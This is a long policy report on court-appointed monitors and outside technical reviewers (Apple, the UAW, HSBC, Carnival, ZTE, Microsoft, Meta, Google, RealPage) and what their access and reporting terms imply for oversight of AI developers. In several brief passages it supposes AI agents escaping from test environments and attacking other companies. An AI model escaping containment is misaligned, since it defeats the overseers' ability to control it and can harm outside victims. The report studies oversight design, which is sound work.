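On 3 December 2026, the day the White House announced the accord's first deadlines, the Department of Justice (2026) released guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. The memo cites the accord and calls for rigorous internal controls that quickly detect and fix problems, but the department says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

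This gives the accord some indirect legal weight. If an AI developer came under criminal investigation, prosecutors could ask whether it had the controls it promised, and a poor answer could make charges or a monitor more likely. But they would still need a crime to charge, and the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agents escaped from a test by accident. A company that lied to investigators about the escape would be much easier to charge.

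If such a case ended in a settlement, some of Galeotti's four factors would favor a monitor and others could weigh against one. The national security risks favor a monitor, as does the lack of a federal regulator that supervises advanced AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration supervises Boeing. But prosecutors must also consider whether a company's voluntary use of outside auditors makes a monitor unnecessary. A developer could point to the auditor it hired under the accord, even though that auditor reports to the company's board and a monitor would report to prosecutors.

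## What monitors were allowed to see and who read their reports

Boeing's 2025 agreement had no access clause for its compliance consultant. A civil antitrust case against Apple provides a much fuller example. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found after a trial that Apple had helped five publishers raise e-book prices, and she imposed a monitor that Apple did not want. The exact wording of the monitor's powers mattered a great deal because nobody could count on Apple's goodwill.

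### The parts of an access clause

The terms appear in Cote's *Plaintiff United States' Final Judgment and Plaintiff States' Order Entering Permanent Injunction* (2013). On reasonable notice, the monitor could:

- interview any Apple employee, informally or on the record, with the employee's lawyer present;
- inspect and copy any documents that Apple possessed or controlled;
- require Apple to compile documents or data and submit them in a form the monitor chose.

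The power to demand compilations would be especially useful at an AI developer. A monitor might want a list of every test in the past year in which a model reached an outside system, and the company may never have made one. The word "controlled" would usually cover logs that a cloud provider stores for the company, because a company usually controls any records it has a legal right to obtain.

The monitor could use these broad powers only to review Apple's antitrust policies and training. If he came across evidence that Apple was breaking the law, he had to give it to the government and stop investigating. A similar limit could badly weaken oversight of an AI developer. A monitor hired to review the company's containment policy might have no right to the logs that show whether engineers followed it.

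Apple's clause did not mention site visits. HSBC, a bank that accepted a monitor under a 2012 deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), promised access to "all information, documents, records, facilities and/or employees" that the monitor reasonably requested, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026). Neither clause expressly let the monitor log in to the company's systems or test them, although a few orders about software have allowed this. A monitor who only receives copies of documents has to trust that the company searched for them properly.

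Companies also want an exception for legally privileged material, mainly confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. The exception could cover a lot at an AI developer, because companies often have their lawyers commission investigations of security incidents, partly in the hope of keeping the findings privileged. Agreements with prosecutors commonly let the company withhold privileged material but require it to look for another way to give the monitor the information. Cote's order made the government's access to Apple's records subject to privilege, but the clause on the monitor's access did not mention privilege.

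A company has a sensible reason to be careful about showing privileged documents to a monitor, because it may then lose the right to withhold them from people who are suing it. A federal judge can remove this risk by ordering that disclosure to the monitor does not waive the privilege in any other case. The United Auto Workers (UAW), a union with a court-appointed monitor, obtained such an order in 2021. A company with a non-prosecution agreement has no pending case in which to ask for such an order.

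A good clause ends with a way to settle disputes. Apple had ten days to send the government and the states a written objection to anything the monitor did. If they couldn't agree, Apple could go to Judge Cote. Her order also let the government and the states apply to her, but it did not expressly give the monitor that right. He could only send her a report and rely on someone else to act on it.

### Apple and Michael Bromwich

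Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, became Apple's monitor on 16 October 2013. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015) recounts that within six days he asked to interview members of Apple's board. Apple objected that he had started too early, because he was supposed to assess its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment and the company was still writing them. Bromwich replied that private conversations with the judge had led him to believe he should start quickly.

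Apple resisted the interviews and, according to Bromwich, did not send documents it had promised. In November he wrote directly to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and the board, complaining of a "confrontational and obstructionist approach" and urging them to deal with him without going through their outside lawyers. Everyone he had monitored before had agreed to a settlement, and he said none of them had hired outside lawyers to deal with him.

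In January 2014 Cote refused to remove Bromwich or suspend his work, but she confirmed that Apple's employees could have lawyers present at interviews. Apple appealed, and in February the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let Bromwich continue under a narrow reading of the order, one the government had already conceded. He could examine Apple's compliance program and ask for documents and interviews relevant to it, but he could not investigate whether employees were obeying the law.

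Establishing what Bromwich could ask for had taken almost four months of his two-year appointment. The appeal lasted until May 2015, when the Second Circuit upheld Cote's decision to keep him. The judges were uneasy about his behavior, particularly that he had supplied a statement that the government filed with its arguments against Apple. A month before the ruling, Apple's External Compliance Monitor (2015) had reported that he still could not fully evaluate some parts of the program, either because Apple had not finished them or because it had not given him enough information.

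The order's wording, which favored Apple, mostly decided this dispute. Cote was willing to settle arguments quickly, but Apple seldom asked her to. Judge Jesse Furman, who agreed with the appeals court's decision, wrote separately that Apple had "largely sat on its hands" and let its complaints build up. For example, it did not raise the 90-day argument with Cote until the 90 days were nearly over. An AI developer could also let its complaints build up, and a monitor with no right to go to the judge would have to persuade the government to go instead.

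### The United Auto Workers and Neil Barofsky

The UAW accepted a consent decree in 2021 after more than a dozen people pleaded guilty in a corruption scandal that involved its presidents. The decree gave its monitor, Neil Barofsky, a much broader job than Bromwich had. Barofsky could investigate wrongdoing and bring disciplinary charges against union officials.

Between February and July 2024, Barofsky opened several investigations into members of the union's board, including its president. He requested documents, and the union found that each request matched between 10,000 and more than 100,000 electronic records. It handed over a small number. Its lawyers wanted to screen the rest for privileged material and bargaining strategy, and eventually redacted several hundred documents, according to the UAW Monitor. The union argued that Barofsky's request amounted to "a takeover of the UAW's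 computer and email systems", according to ArcaMax's *UAW's court filing highlights tension with federal monitor*.

On 10 June, Barofsky told the court in a report that he might need a judge's help. The union filed a motion on 3 July asking the judge to confirm its right to screen documents, and Barofsky filed his own five days later. The judge heard both sides in November and ruled on 16 December.

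In *Order Granting in Part Monitor's Motion to Enforce Consent Decree*, Judge David Lawson ordered the union to hand over almost everything at once and without redactions. He reasoned that the decree gave the monitor the same authority to bring charges as the union's president and board, who could read any record they needed for an investigation. He rejected the union's argument that the monitor could bring charges but not investigate first, because he thought nobody could responsibly bring a charge without looking at the evidence. He was not persuaded by Barofsky's argument that his own role as monitor was like that of a receiver, someone a court puts in charge of a troubled organization.

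Only a small exception survived. The union could temporarily hold back minutes and recordings of meetings about legal advice or bargaining strategy while its lawyers reviewed them, but it had to list any it then refused to hand over. Lawson also limited Barofsky's use of the documents. Before passing on anything that might be privileged, even to the government, Barofsky had to tell the union and give it time to object. If the union objected, he needed the court's permission.

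This arrangement would work well for an AI developer's trade secrets, because the monitor sees the material first and any argument about sharing it comes later. If the argument came first, the company would control the timetable, and the logs of a large AI system could contain far more than 100,000 records.

Unlike Bromwich, Barofsky had a decree that gave him authority to investigate, the government's support, and a judge willing to rule on a motion he had filed himself, but he still lost most of a year.

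### HSBC's auditors and Carnival's ships

In the best-known problems at HSBC and the cruise company Carnival, managers interfered with what an overseer would later examine, rather than refusing a request.

HSBC entered its DPA after failures in its controls allowed criminals to launder about $881 million in drug money. Its monitor, Michael Cherkasky, delivered a report of more than a thousand pages in January 2015. He found that senior managers in the American part of HSBC's Global Banking and Markets business had fought a 2014 review of how they checked customers' identities. He described "combativeness, overblown complaints about factual inaccuracy, and a basic lack of co-operativeness", according to a Financial Times account carried by Euro2day.

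Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC monitor cites management resistance amidst progress* makes clear that the managers were resisting HSBC's own auditors and compliance staff, though people sometimes describe this as resistance to the monitor. At least for a while, the managers succeeded in making the final audit report more favorable than it should have been. This may be harder to detect than an open refusal, because a monitor with perfect access to the company's files would find a reassuring audit report and might never learn what the auditors had originally wanted to write. Cherkasky, the monitor, found out during his own review of the bank's US operations.

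Without a court ruling, HSBC's leaders moved to reassign the people responsible and cut their bonuses, and the chief executive told senior staff to respect the auditors' independence. The bank had a strong reason to respond, since prosecutors could still revive the charges. But Cherkasky thought good intentions at the top were not enough. NAFCU's *HSBC Not Moving Fast Enough on AML Compliance Corrections* (2015) quotes the public summary as saying that the attitude of senior executives "is not sufficient for a cultural transformation".

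HSBC also could not show its monitor some information because the bank did not have it. Prosecutors told the court in 2016 that some of HSBC's foreign affiliates had struggled to get information about their customers, and that computer problems had left the bank without data it needed to detect risky transactions (Malay Mail, 2016). An AI developer that did not keep complete test logs would have the same problem, so an order should require it to create and preserve these records as well as hand them over.

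Carnival's subsidiary Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty to crimes connected with dumping oily waste at sea, and a judge sentenced it to five years' probation in 2017. Carnival's ships that used US ports had to follow an environmental plan supervised by an outside auditor and a court-appointed monitor. Inspectors were able to board the ships, but Carnival secretly sent teams to prepare ships before the inspectors arrived.

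The inspectors were supposed to learn how crews behaved when no inspection was expected, and preparing for a visit could hide that. Preparation isn't always wrong, since it can lead a company to fix a leak. Travel Weekly's *Details emerge in Carnival Corp.'s environmental-compliance case* reports that Carnival had voluntarily disclosed most or all of the environmental violations listed in the monitor's 205-page report. The inspection visits were likely to be the main point of dispute.

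In March 2019, about two years into the probation, the federal probation office asked the court to act. In April, Judge Patricia Seitz said she was considering temporarily banning Carnival's ships from US ports (Fortune, 2019). By June the company had admitted six violations of probation. According to the Justice Department, two of them concerned the secret teams, which had interfered with the court's supervision. Carnival also agreed to let the monitor supervise it more strictly (The Maritime Executive describes the new terms).

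The judge's threat clearly mattered. The company settled within about three months after the probation office took the problem to court. But in 2022 Princess admitted another violation: it had failed to keep its internal investigation office independent. Like HSBC's auditors, those investigators produced information that outside overseers needed.

A clause that requires notice before every inspection makes this sort of preparation easy. An AI developer might prepare by running extra safety tests on one model just before the monitor arrives, or by moving a risky experiment to another team for a week. Unannounced visits would help, but automatic logs that employees cannot edit would probably help more, because they record what happened before anyone knew an inspection was coming.

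### ZTE and records in other countries

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 in a case over its US sanctions violations. ZTE and the Justice Department had agreed on a monitor, but Judge Ed Kinkeade rejected their choice. Monahan, Snyder and colleagues (2017) explain that he appointed James Stanton, a former Texas judge, and made him an officer of the court. Kinkeade also removed the department's role in reviewing the monitor's work plan. He could make these changes because ZTE was pleading guilty.

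A year later, the Commerce Department found that ZTE had broken a related settlement and banned American companies from supplying it. ZTE depended so heavily on American parts that it had to stop its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it agreed to pay $1.4 billion and accept a second team of overseers for ten years. The department would choose this team, which would check ZTE's compliance with export controls in real time, according to RCR Wireless.

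Until October 2018, ZTE's two sets of overseers had different powers. Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018) reports that Kinkeade that month extended Stanton's term by two years, to March 2022, and gave him powers to match those of the Commerce Department's overseer. The new terms covered "documents, information, facilities, and personnel". Stanton had by then worked under narrower terms for about a year and a half. PhoneArena's *ZTE's troubles are far from over, as court-appointed monitor gets term extension* describes the extension as a further penalty for ZTE's earlier failure to discipline employees, so the extension does not show that ZTE had refused Stanton a particular document.

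ZTE's position changed because the Commerce Department was willing to use a sanction that the company could not survive for long. The judge then used his own authority to raise Stanton's powers to the same level.

An American judge could order ZTE to open its records but could not change the law in China, where the company had its headquarters. On 26 October 2018, about three weeks after Kinkeade's order, China adopted a law that forbids organizations there from giving evidence or assistance to foreign authorities in criminal cases without the government's permission. A 2021 law on data security has a similar rule for data stored in China. It is unclear how much either law limited Stanton's work. But a company in that position may have to choose which country's law to break, and its monitor cannot get the files just by visiting the office and asking for them.

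HSBC is a better example of how foreign law can restrict a monitor. Cherkasky needed permission from foreign regulators to see confidential client information in several countries. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he and HSBC had to promise confidentiality to get much of it. American AI developers do less of their business abroad than a global bank does, but they have foreign offices, customers and data centers. A monitor who wanted records about European users, for instance, would have to take account of European privacy law.

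### Why the public could not read the HSBC report

The type of settlement largely determines who can read a monitor's findings. Barofsky reports only to the district court, and his reports are generally on the public docket. Bromwich sent his to Apple, the government, the states and the judge, with confidential material removed from the public version. Cherkasky's went to HSBC, the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. HSBC's agreement kept them secret unless the Justice Department decided that disclosure would help it do its job or the law required disclosure.

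Judge John Gleeson, who had to approve the delay of HSBC's trial, wanted a larger role. In 2013 he approved the DPA on the condition that prosecutors file public quarterly reports. He wrote that a criminal case on his docket was "not window dressing", and that the court was not "a potted plant". The public learned from the quarterly reports about the managers who had fought the auditors. In April 2015 he told prosecutors to give him Cherkasky's full report as well.

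That November, Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania, wrote to Gleeson without a lawyer's help. He thought the report might support a complaint he had made against the bank. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to publish the report and granted it in part. He would have removed employees' identities and details that criminals could use, and kept five of the six appendices on individual countries sealed.

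HSBC and the government appealed together and won. The public has a presumptive right to see a "judicial document", which is one that is relevant to a judge's work and useful in it. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017) held that Cherkasky's report was not one, because Gleeson had no current task for which he needed it:

- A judge has no general power to supervise how prosecutors carry out a DPA. Courts presume that prosecutors are behaving properly unless there is evidence that they are not.
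- Under the Speedy Trial Act, he only had to check that the agreement was genuine, as the D.C. Circuit had held in *Fokker*.
- The report might become relevant later, if prosecutors revived the charges or asked to dismiss them. That possibility did not make it a judicial document now.

The court left some room for an exception. The judge might be justified in looking further if a whistleblower wrote to the judge with evidence of misconduct by prosecutors, but not because the bank was making slow progress.

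*Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*, from the University of Virginia School of Law, makes its view of the decision clear in its title. The ruling follows from *Fokker*, since a judge who has no say over the terms of a DPA has little reason to read about compliance with them. But outsiders would need evidence of misconduct to get a judge involved, and the document most likely to contain it is secret. The ruling also removed the basis for the quarterly reports that Gleeson had ordered, so the public might never hear about a similar problem at another company.

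### Freedom-of-information requests

The Second Circuit suggested that people could still ask for the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency can withhold records that fall under one of nine exemptions, but since 2016 it has usually also had to show that releasing them would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects.

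An earlier attempt to obtain a monitor's reports involved Siemens, the German engineering company, which pleaded guilty in 2008 in a foreign bribery case. Its monitor was Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. In 2014 the nonprofit news organization 100Reporters sued the Justice Department for Waigel's reports and related records. After reading samples, Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled partly for each side in 2018, more than five years after Waigel had finished his work as monitor.

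Suits against the FTC have had similarly limited results. EPIC sued the agency in 2018 for the complete Facebook assessments, but the public versions are still heavily redacted.

Contreras was also the judge when the journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, who had requested the HSBC report in July 2019, sued for it that October. Both sides eventually agreed that the report fell under Exemption 8, which protects reports connected with the supervision of financial institutions. Contreras first ruled that this was enough to keep the whole report secret. In March 2024 Rogers (2024), writing for the D.C. Circuit, disagreed and sent the case back because the government had not properly shown that releasing each part would cause harm.

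Contreras then read the version that Gleeson had redacted and ruled for the government again on 15 January 2026. His opinion is useful because he examined each argument for secrecy separately and did not accept them all:

- The government said criminals could exploit the weaknesses in the report. Contreras thought that further redactions would solve this.
- It said disclosure would damage public confidence in HSBC. He found this hard to believe ten years later, after prosecutors had dropped the charges because the bank had complied.
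- It said employees would be less open with future monitors. He accepted this as a reason to withhold many of the findings, but not the routine parts of the report.
- It said foreign regulators would stop cooperating if any part came out. He accepted this as a reason to withhold everything.

The last argument succeeded largely because Britain's regulator gave sworn evidence. The regulator said it had expected the whole report to remain confidential, believed that publishing it would be a crime under British law, and warned that it might refuse to share information with foreign regulators in future. The report is now more than eleven years old. Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed, and the two sides were still filing briefs seven years after the original request.

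An AI developer could not use Exemption 8, because it is not a financial institution. Its monitor's report would probably raise questions under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption to include information that a company customarily and actually keeps private, at least if the government has promised to protect it. Most of what a monitor would learn about an unreleased model fits that description.

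### Candor and public reporting

The main argument for secrecy is that employees tell a monitor more if their words will not end up in the news. Cherkasky told Gleeson that he depended on "full, open and candid cooperation from employees at all levels" of HSBC. The *Brief of the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce joined, adds that without secrecy, banks and their examiners would avoid difficult conversations and stop putting things in writing.

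This argument is more convincing for individuals than for companies. HSBC had confessed to crimes and promised to cooperate fully or face prosecution, so it could hardly refuse to open its files because a redacted report might be published later. Contreras doubted that banks in that position would become much less cooperative. Employees have more freedom to keep quiet, and removing their names from a report does not always protect them, because colleagues can recognize the only engineer who runs a certain test from a description of the job.

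But the argument does not justify keeping everything secret. Cherkasky himself said that prosecutors could release a redacted report without hurting his work, although he worried that it would lack important context. A monitor can also publish important conclusions, such as that a company did not keep complete logs of its containment tests, without repeating what people said in interviews or exposing them.

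In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (Harvard Law Review, 2023), Duke University law professor Veronica Root Martinez argues that the public should learn how a monitorship turned out, which does not require publishing the monitor's full report. When a company's misconduct has affected many people, they have an interest in knowing whether the company has reformed. Public results would also help show whether monitors are worth their cost.

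The UAW case gives some support to this idea. Barofsky told union members in his June 2024 report that their leaders were holding up his investigations, and the union was in court 23 days later. The union may have been responding more to the threat of a motion than to the publicity. Still, he kept investigating while reporting publicly. Secrecy matters most to monitors who rely on voluntary cooperation, and the judge's order gave Barofsky access that did not depend on the union's goodwill.

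Security is a better reason for caution with AI developers. A detailed account of how a model escaped from its test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and redactions that were adequate for a ten-year-old banking report might not be enough for a system still in use. Monitors should therefore write a public report with their conclusions and a confidential one with the technical details. The settlement should require both, because a journalist who has to sue for the information may not get it until after the monitorship ends.

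### What other governments can learn

Under an agreement like HSBC's, people outside the settlement have no right to the monitor's findings, even if the company's conduct harmed them. If an AI developer's agents attacked another company, the victim might never learn whether the developer had fixed the problem.

Foreign governments can make FOIA requests to most US agencies, but they can expect no more than a journalist would get. Britain's regulator received Cherkasky's reports because it had its own case against HSBC and chose him for a similar role under its own order. The Federal Reserve did the same. Using the same monitor spared HSBC several separate investigations of the same controls and gave both regulators a direct source of information.

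Regulators that contribute information to a monitor are not necessarily entitled to see the resulting report. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce say the HSBC monitor's report includes supervisory material from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Central Bank of Malaysia, but HSBC's monitor agreement named neither as a recipient.

If the Justice Department reached a deferred prosecution agreement with an AI developer, the European Commission would have to negotiate at the start for a copy of the monitor's reports or use its powers under the AI Act to ask the developer for one. The developer might reply that its American agreement requires confidentiality, so a government that wants a monitor's findings should try to settle the confidentiality question before the monitor begins work.

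## Orders that gave outsiders access to software and algorithms

The monitors at Apple and HSBC were checking policies and procedures, so they mostly read documents and interviewed people. In the Microsoft, Meta, Google and RealPage cases, the government wanted the company's software to work differently, and someone outside the company had to check whether it did. These four cases are the closest precedents for an outside check on AI models.

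### Microsoft's technical committee

In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in personal computer operating systems. Microsoft settled with the federal government and nine states on the terms in the Justice Department's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment*. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the judgment in November 2002, after the public submitted more than 32,000 comments.

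The judgment set up a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. They worked at Microsoft full time and could hire their own staff. Microsoft paid for all of it, although there seems to be no official public total of what it spent. The committee could:

- read and work with the source code of Microsoft's software, under a confidentiality agreement;
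- use any systems or equipment that Microsoft's own employees could use;
- interview employees, inspect documents and buildings, and have Microsoft compile data.

Few overseers have had such good access, but the judgment strictly limited what they could do with it. Committee members could not testify, and the government could not use their findings as evidence in court, so it had to prove any violation they discovered with other evidence. These limits probably made Microsoft more willing to open its code, but they also made the committee's work much less useful in a dispute.

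The committee's hardest job concerned **protocols**, the rules that computers follow when they exchange messages. A Windows computer uses them to log in to an office network or find a printer, for example. Microsoft had to license the more than 100 protocols that Windows used to communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies could make servers that worked equally well with Windows. Rivals could only use the protocols if Microsoft explained them properly.

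The committee's engineers could not tell whether thousands of pages of technical documentation were complete just by reading them, so they wrote their own software using only the documentation. If their program could not communicate with Windows, something in the documentation was wrong or missing. They also recorded real traffic between Microsoft's machines and compared it with the documentation.

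They found many errors. The Justice Department had said that the settlement would provide for "swift resolution of technical disputes", but in 2006, more than three years into the judgment, Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation and to extend the protocol terms by two years. Most of the other terms were due to expire in November 2007. Kollar-Kotelly extended those too, over Microsoft's objection, because rivals had still not received complete and accurate documentation. She said the extension was not a punishment. Both sides agreed to a further extension, and the judgment ended in May 2011, three and a half years late.

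The committee's access worked well in that its engineers found faults that Microsoft's managers might never have reported. But getting Microsoft to fix a fault took much longer than finding it. Microsoft was also documenting protocols that it had designed itself and that changed fairly slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times in the period Microsoft needed to document one set.

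### Meta's housing ads

Among the people an advertiser wants to reach, Facebook's software predicts who is likely to respond to an ad and mostly shows it to them. An apartment ad aimed at all adults in a city might therefore go mainly to white users, even if the landlord never asked for that. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over this and over the options Meta gave advertisers for choosing an audience. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the **variance reduction system**, which makes the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience that could have seen it.

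The two sides did not yet know how well such a system could work, so they postponed setting targets for it. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), they met every month while Meta developed and tested the system. If they had failed to agree on targets, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 and the government could have gone back to court. They reached agreement in early January 2023, and the judge made the targets part of a court order lasting until 27 June 2026.

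This was a sensible way to set a target for a system that did not exist yet. Meta knew far more about its own software than the government did, but it couldn't stall, because without targets it would have lost the settlement.

### How the measure works

The measure compares the housing ad's impressions with a baseline set of impressions from the eligible audience. An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more in the baseline.

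Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment to 10,000 people, half of them women. The women use Facebook more, so over the past month they saw 600,000 ads of all kinds and the men saw 400,000. The baseline is therefore 60% women and 40% men. Meta then shows the apartment ad 2,000 times, 1,040 times to women (52%) and 960 times to men (48%).

To get the **variance**, add up the differences between the two sets of percentages, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divide by two:

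Variance = ½ × (|60% − 52%| + |40% − 48%|) = 8%

Meta would have to move 8% of the impressions, or 160, from men to women to match the baseline. Dividing by two avoids counting each move twice.

The calculation for race and ethnicity uses four groups. With invented figures for the same ad, it might look like this:

| Group | Baseline | The ad's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
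| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| African American | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12%. Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postal areas rather than asking them, and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's race.

The order sets two limits for variance, 10% and 5%. The apartment ad is within the 10% limit for sex but exceeds the 5% limit, and it exceeds both for race. The targets apply to **coverage**, the percentage of all housing ads in a four-month period that are within the limit, so no single ad has to pass. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For example, Meta had to bring 80.6% of ads with at least 300 impressions within the 10% limit for sex by April, 84.8% by August and 90.2% by December.

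While an ad is running, the system keeps measuring its variance and tries to correct it. Facebook runs an automatic auction among advertisers each time there is space to show someone an ad. If the apartment ad has reached too few women, the system can raise the landlord's bid when the next viewer seems likely to improve the balance, and lower it when the viewer seems likely to worsen it. The system isn't given the viewer's sex or race, so it uses a numerical summary of the viewer to predict which change will help.

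### What Guidehouse checked

The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's figures. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's access clause was much narrower than the Microsoft committee's, because Meta had to provide only the information "necessary to verify compliance" with the targets. If the two disagreed about what was necessary, the dispute could go to the judge after about six weeks of talks.

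In practice, Guidehouse received a table with one row per ad. Each row gave the baseline and actual impressions for each group, along with the variance that Meta had calculated. Guidehouse redid the arithmetic. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, and its figures matched Meta's exactly:

| Test | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Result |
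|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race/ethnicity, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race/ethnicity, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met the target by a smaller margin in September to December 2023, when the final targets first applied. Guidehouse reported that 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, against the same target of 80.1%.

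Matching arithmetic does not prove much if the numbers in the table are wrong. Guidehouse could not trace them back to individual users, partly because Meta drew a sample of about 6,000 people and then discarded the full list of each ad's eligible audience because storing it would have taken too much space.

Guidehouse tested the calculation by creating 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary ads and having Meta run them through its real sampling process. Women made up 56.66% of both the imaginary audience and Meta's samples, so the sampling did not favor either sex. Guidehouse also compared Meta's method of estimating race with its own version.

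Guidehouse then looked for odd entries in the real data, such as ads whose impressions by sex and by race added up to very different totals. Meta had explanations for these, but Guidehouse recalculated the results as if every such ad had failed. Coverage for race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. This is a good way to deal with a company's explanations, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether to believe them.

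### An independent test with real ads

The invented data could show that Meta's calculation was sound, but not that Meta had counted the impressions of real ads correctly. Outside researchers Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system itself, using only ordinary advertising accounts. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, they ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as hair products, golf and universities. They labeled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on the variance reduction system for that ad. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records so that they could infer viewers' race from where the ads appeared.

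The system clearly changed who saw the ads. In the 18 pairs that measured race, every unlabeled ad had a variance above 10% and every labeled ad was below that. The system had less to correct for sex, because 15 of the 18 unlabeled ads were already below 5%. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the labeled ads. This is a weakness because it made those ads more likely to look close to the baseline, but it would not explain why the unlabeled ads were so different.

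The system also caused labeled ads to reach 9.82% fewer people on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. The landlord or employer pays this extra cost, and Meta does not tell them how the system has changed their bids.

Another of their experiments compared a binding promise with a voluntary one. The court's targets covered only housing ads, but Meta had volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads too, as its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes. The researchers ran the same hair product ad under each label. Without the system, 60% to 65% of its impressions went to Black users. This fell to about 43% or 44% with the housing label, but was still 55% to 60% with the job and credit labels. Meta seems to have applied the system much more weakly where no court could check the result. The experiment is not conclusive, because it used one ad with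 three repetitions for each label, but comparisons like this within the same company and technology are rare.

Imana and colleagues also found ways to meet the targets without helping many people:

- The measure counts impressions, not people. If the baseline is half women, Meta could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero.
- An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% had 78.9% of all the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected.
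- Meta could reduce variance by showing an ad less to the group that sees it most, without showing it more to anyone else.

The researchers do not say that Meta exploited the loophole for large ads. They recommend closing it by setting separate targets for large and small ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system doesn't account for other protected characteristics, such as disability, and that Meta doesn't release enough data for a full independent audit.

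Guidehouse was asked only to verify the agreed numbers, not to look for any of these problems, and it could do its job well while large ads went uncorrected.

The agreement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, and no extension seems to have been publicly announced. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the most recent from late 2024. The page therefore does not show whether Guidehouse reviewed the five later four-month periods that should have ended before the agreement expired. The agreement did not require Meta to keep the system running afterwards.

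### Google's search engine

Google's technical committee has a much broader task than Guidehouse had. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. He decided on the remedies on 2 September 2025, but the two sides could not agree on how to word them, as he wrote in a later opinion published by the Justice Department. The final judgment followed on 5 December and lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

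Google has to share some of its search data with competitors and license its results to them. The committee helps the government and the court carry this out. It also recommends the security standards competitors must meet before receiving any data, so it will help write some of the rules as well as check compliance. PYMNTS reports that its members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, behavioral science and data ethics, and cannot have worked recently for Google or its rivals. They can see Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules.

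Generative AI hardly featured in search when the government sued in 2020, but Mehta wrote that it "plays a significant role in these remedies". His restrictions on exclusive deals also cover Google's generative AI products, to stop Google from using such deals to dominate AI as it did search. Google (2025) then told the court that the government's definition of those products was too broad and went beyond the September opinion.

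The committee may therefore be the first court-ordered body of outside experts with a right to examine software at a leading AI developer. It can use that right only to enforce an antitrust judgment. Its members could ask how Google distributes its AI assistant, for example, but would have no obvious reason to ask whether the assistant can help someone make a weapon.

Mehta made the provisions on the committee effective immediately, while most other provisions took effect 60 days later. Both Google and the government have appealed, according to *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a report from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University. The appeals still seemed to be pending in early December 2026. Little is public yet about the committee's members or what it has examined.

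### RealPage's rent software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them keep rents high. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting this.

The Justice Department (2025) explains that the settlement has separate rules for model training, when RealPage analyzes data to create the model, and runtime operation, when a landlord uses the finished software to price particular apartments. At runtime, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to set rents. RealPage can still train models on such data, but National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the data must be at least 12 months old and cannot come from active leases. The models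 also can't estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state.

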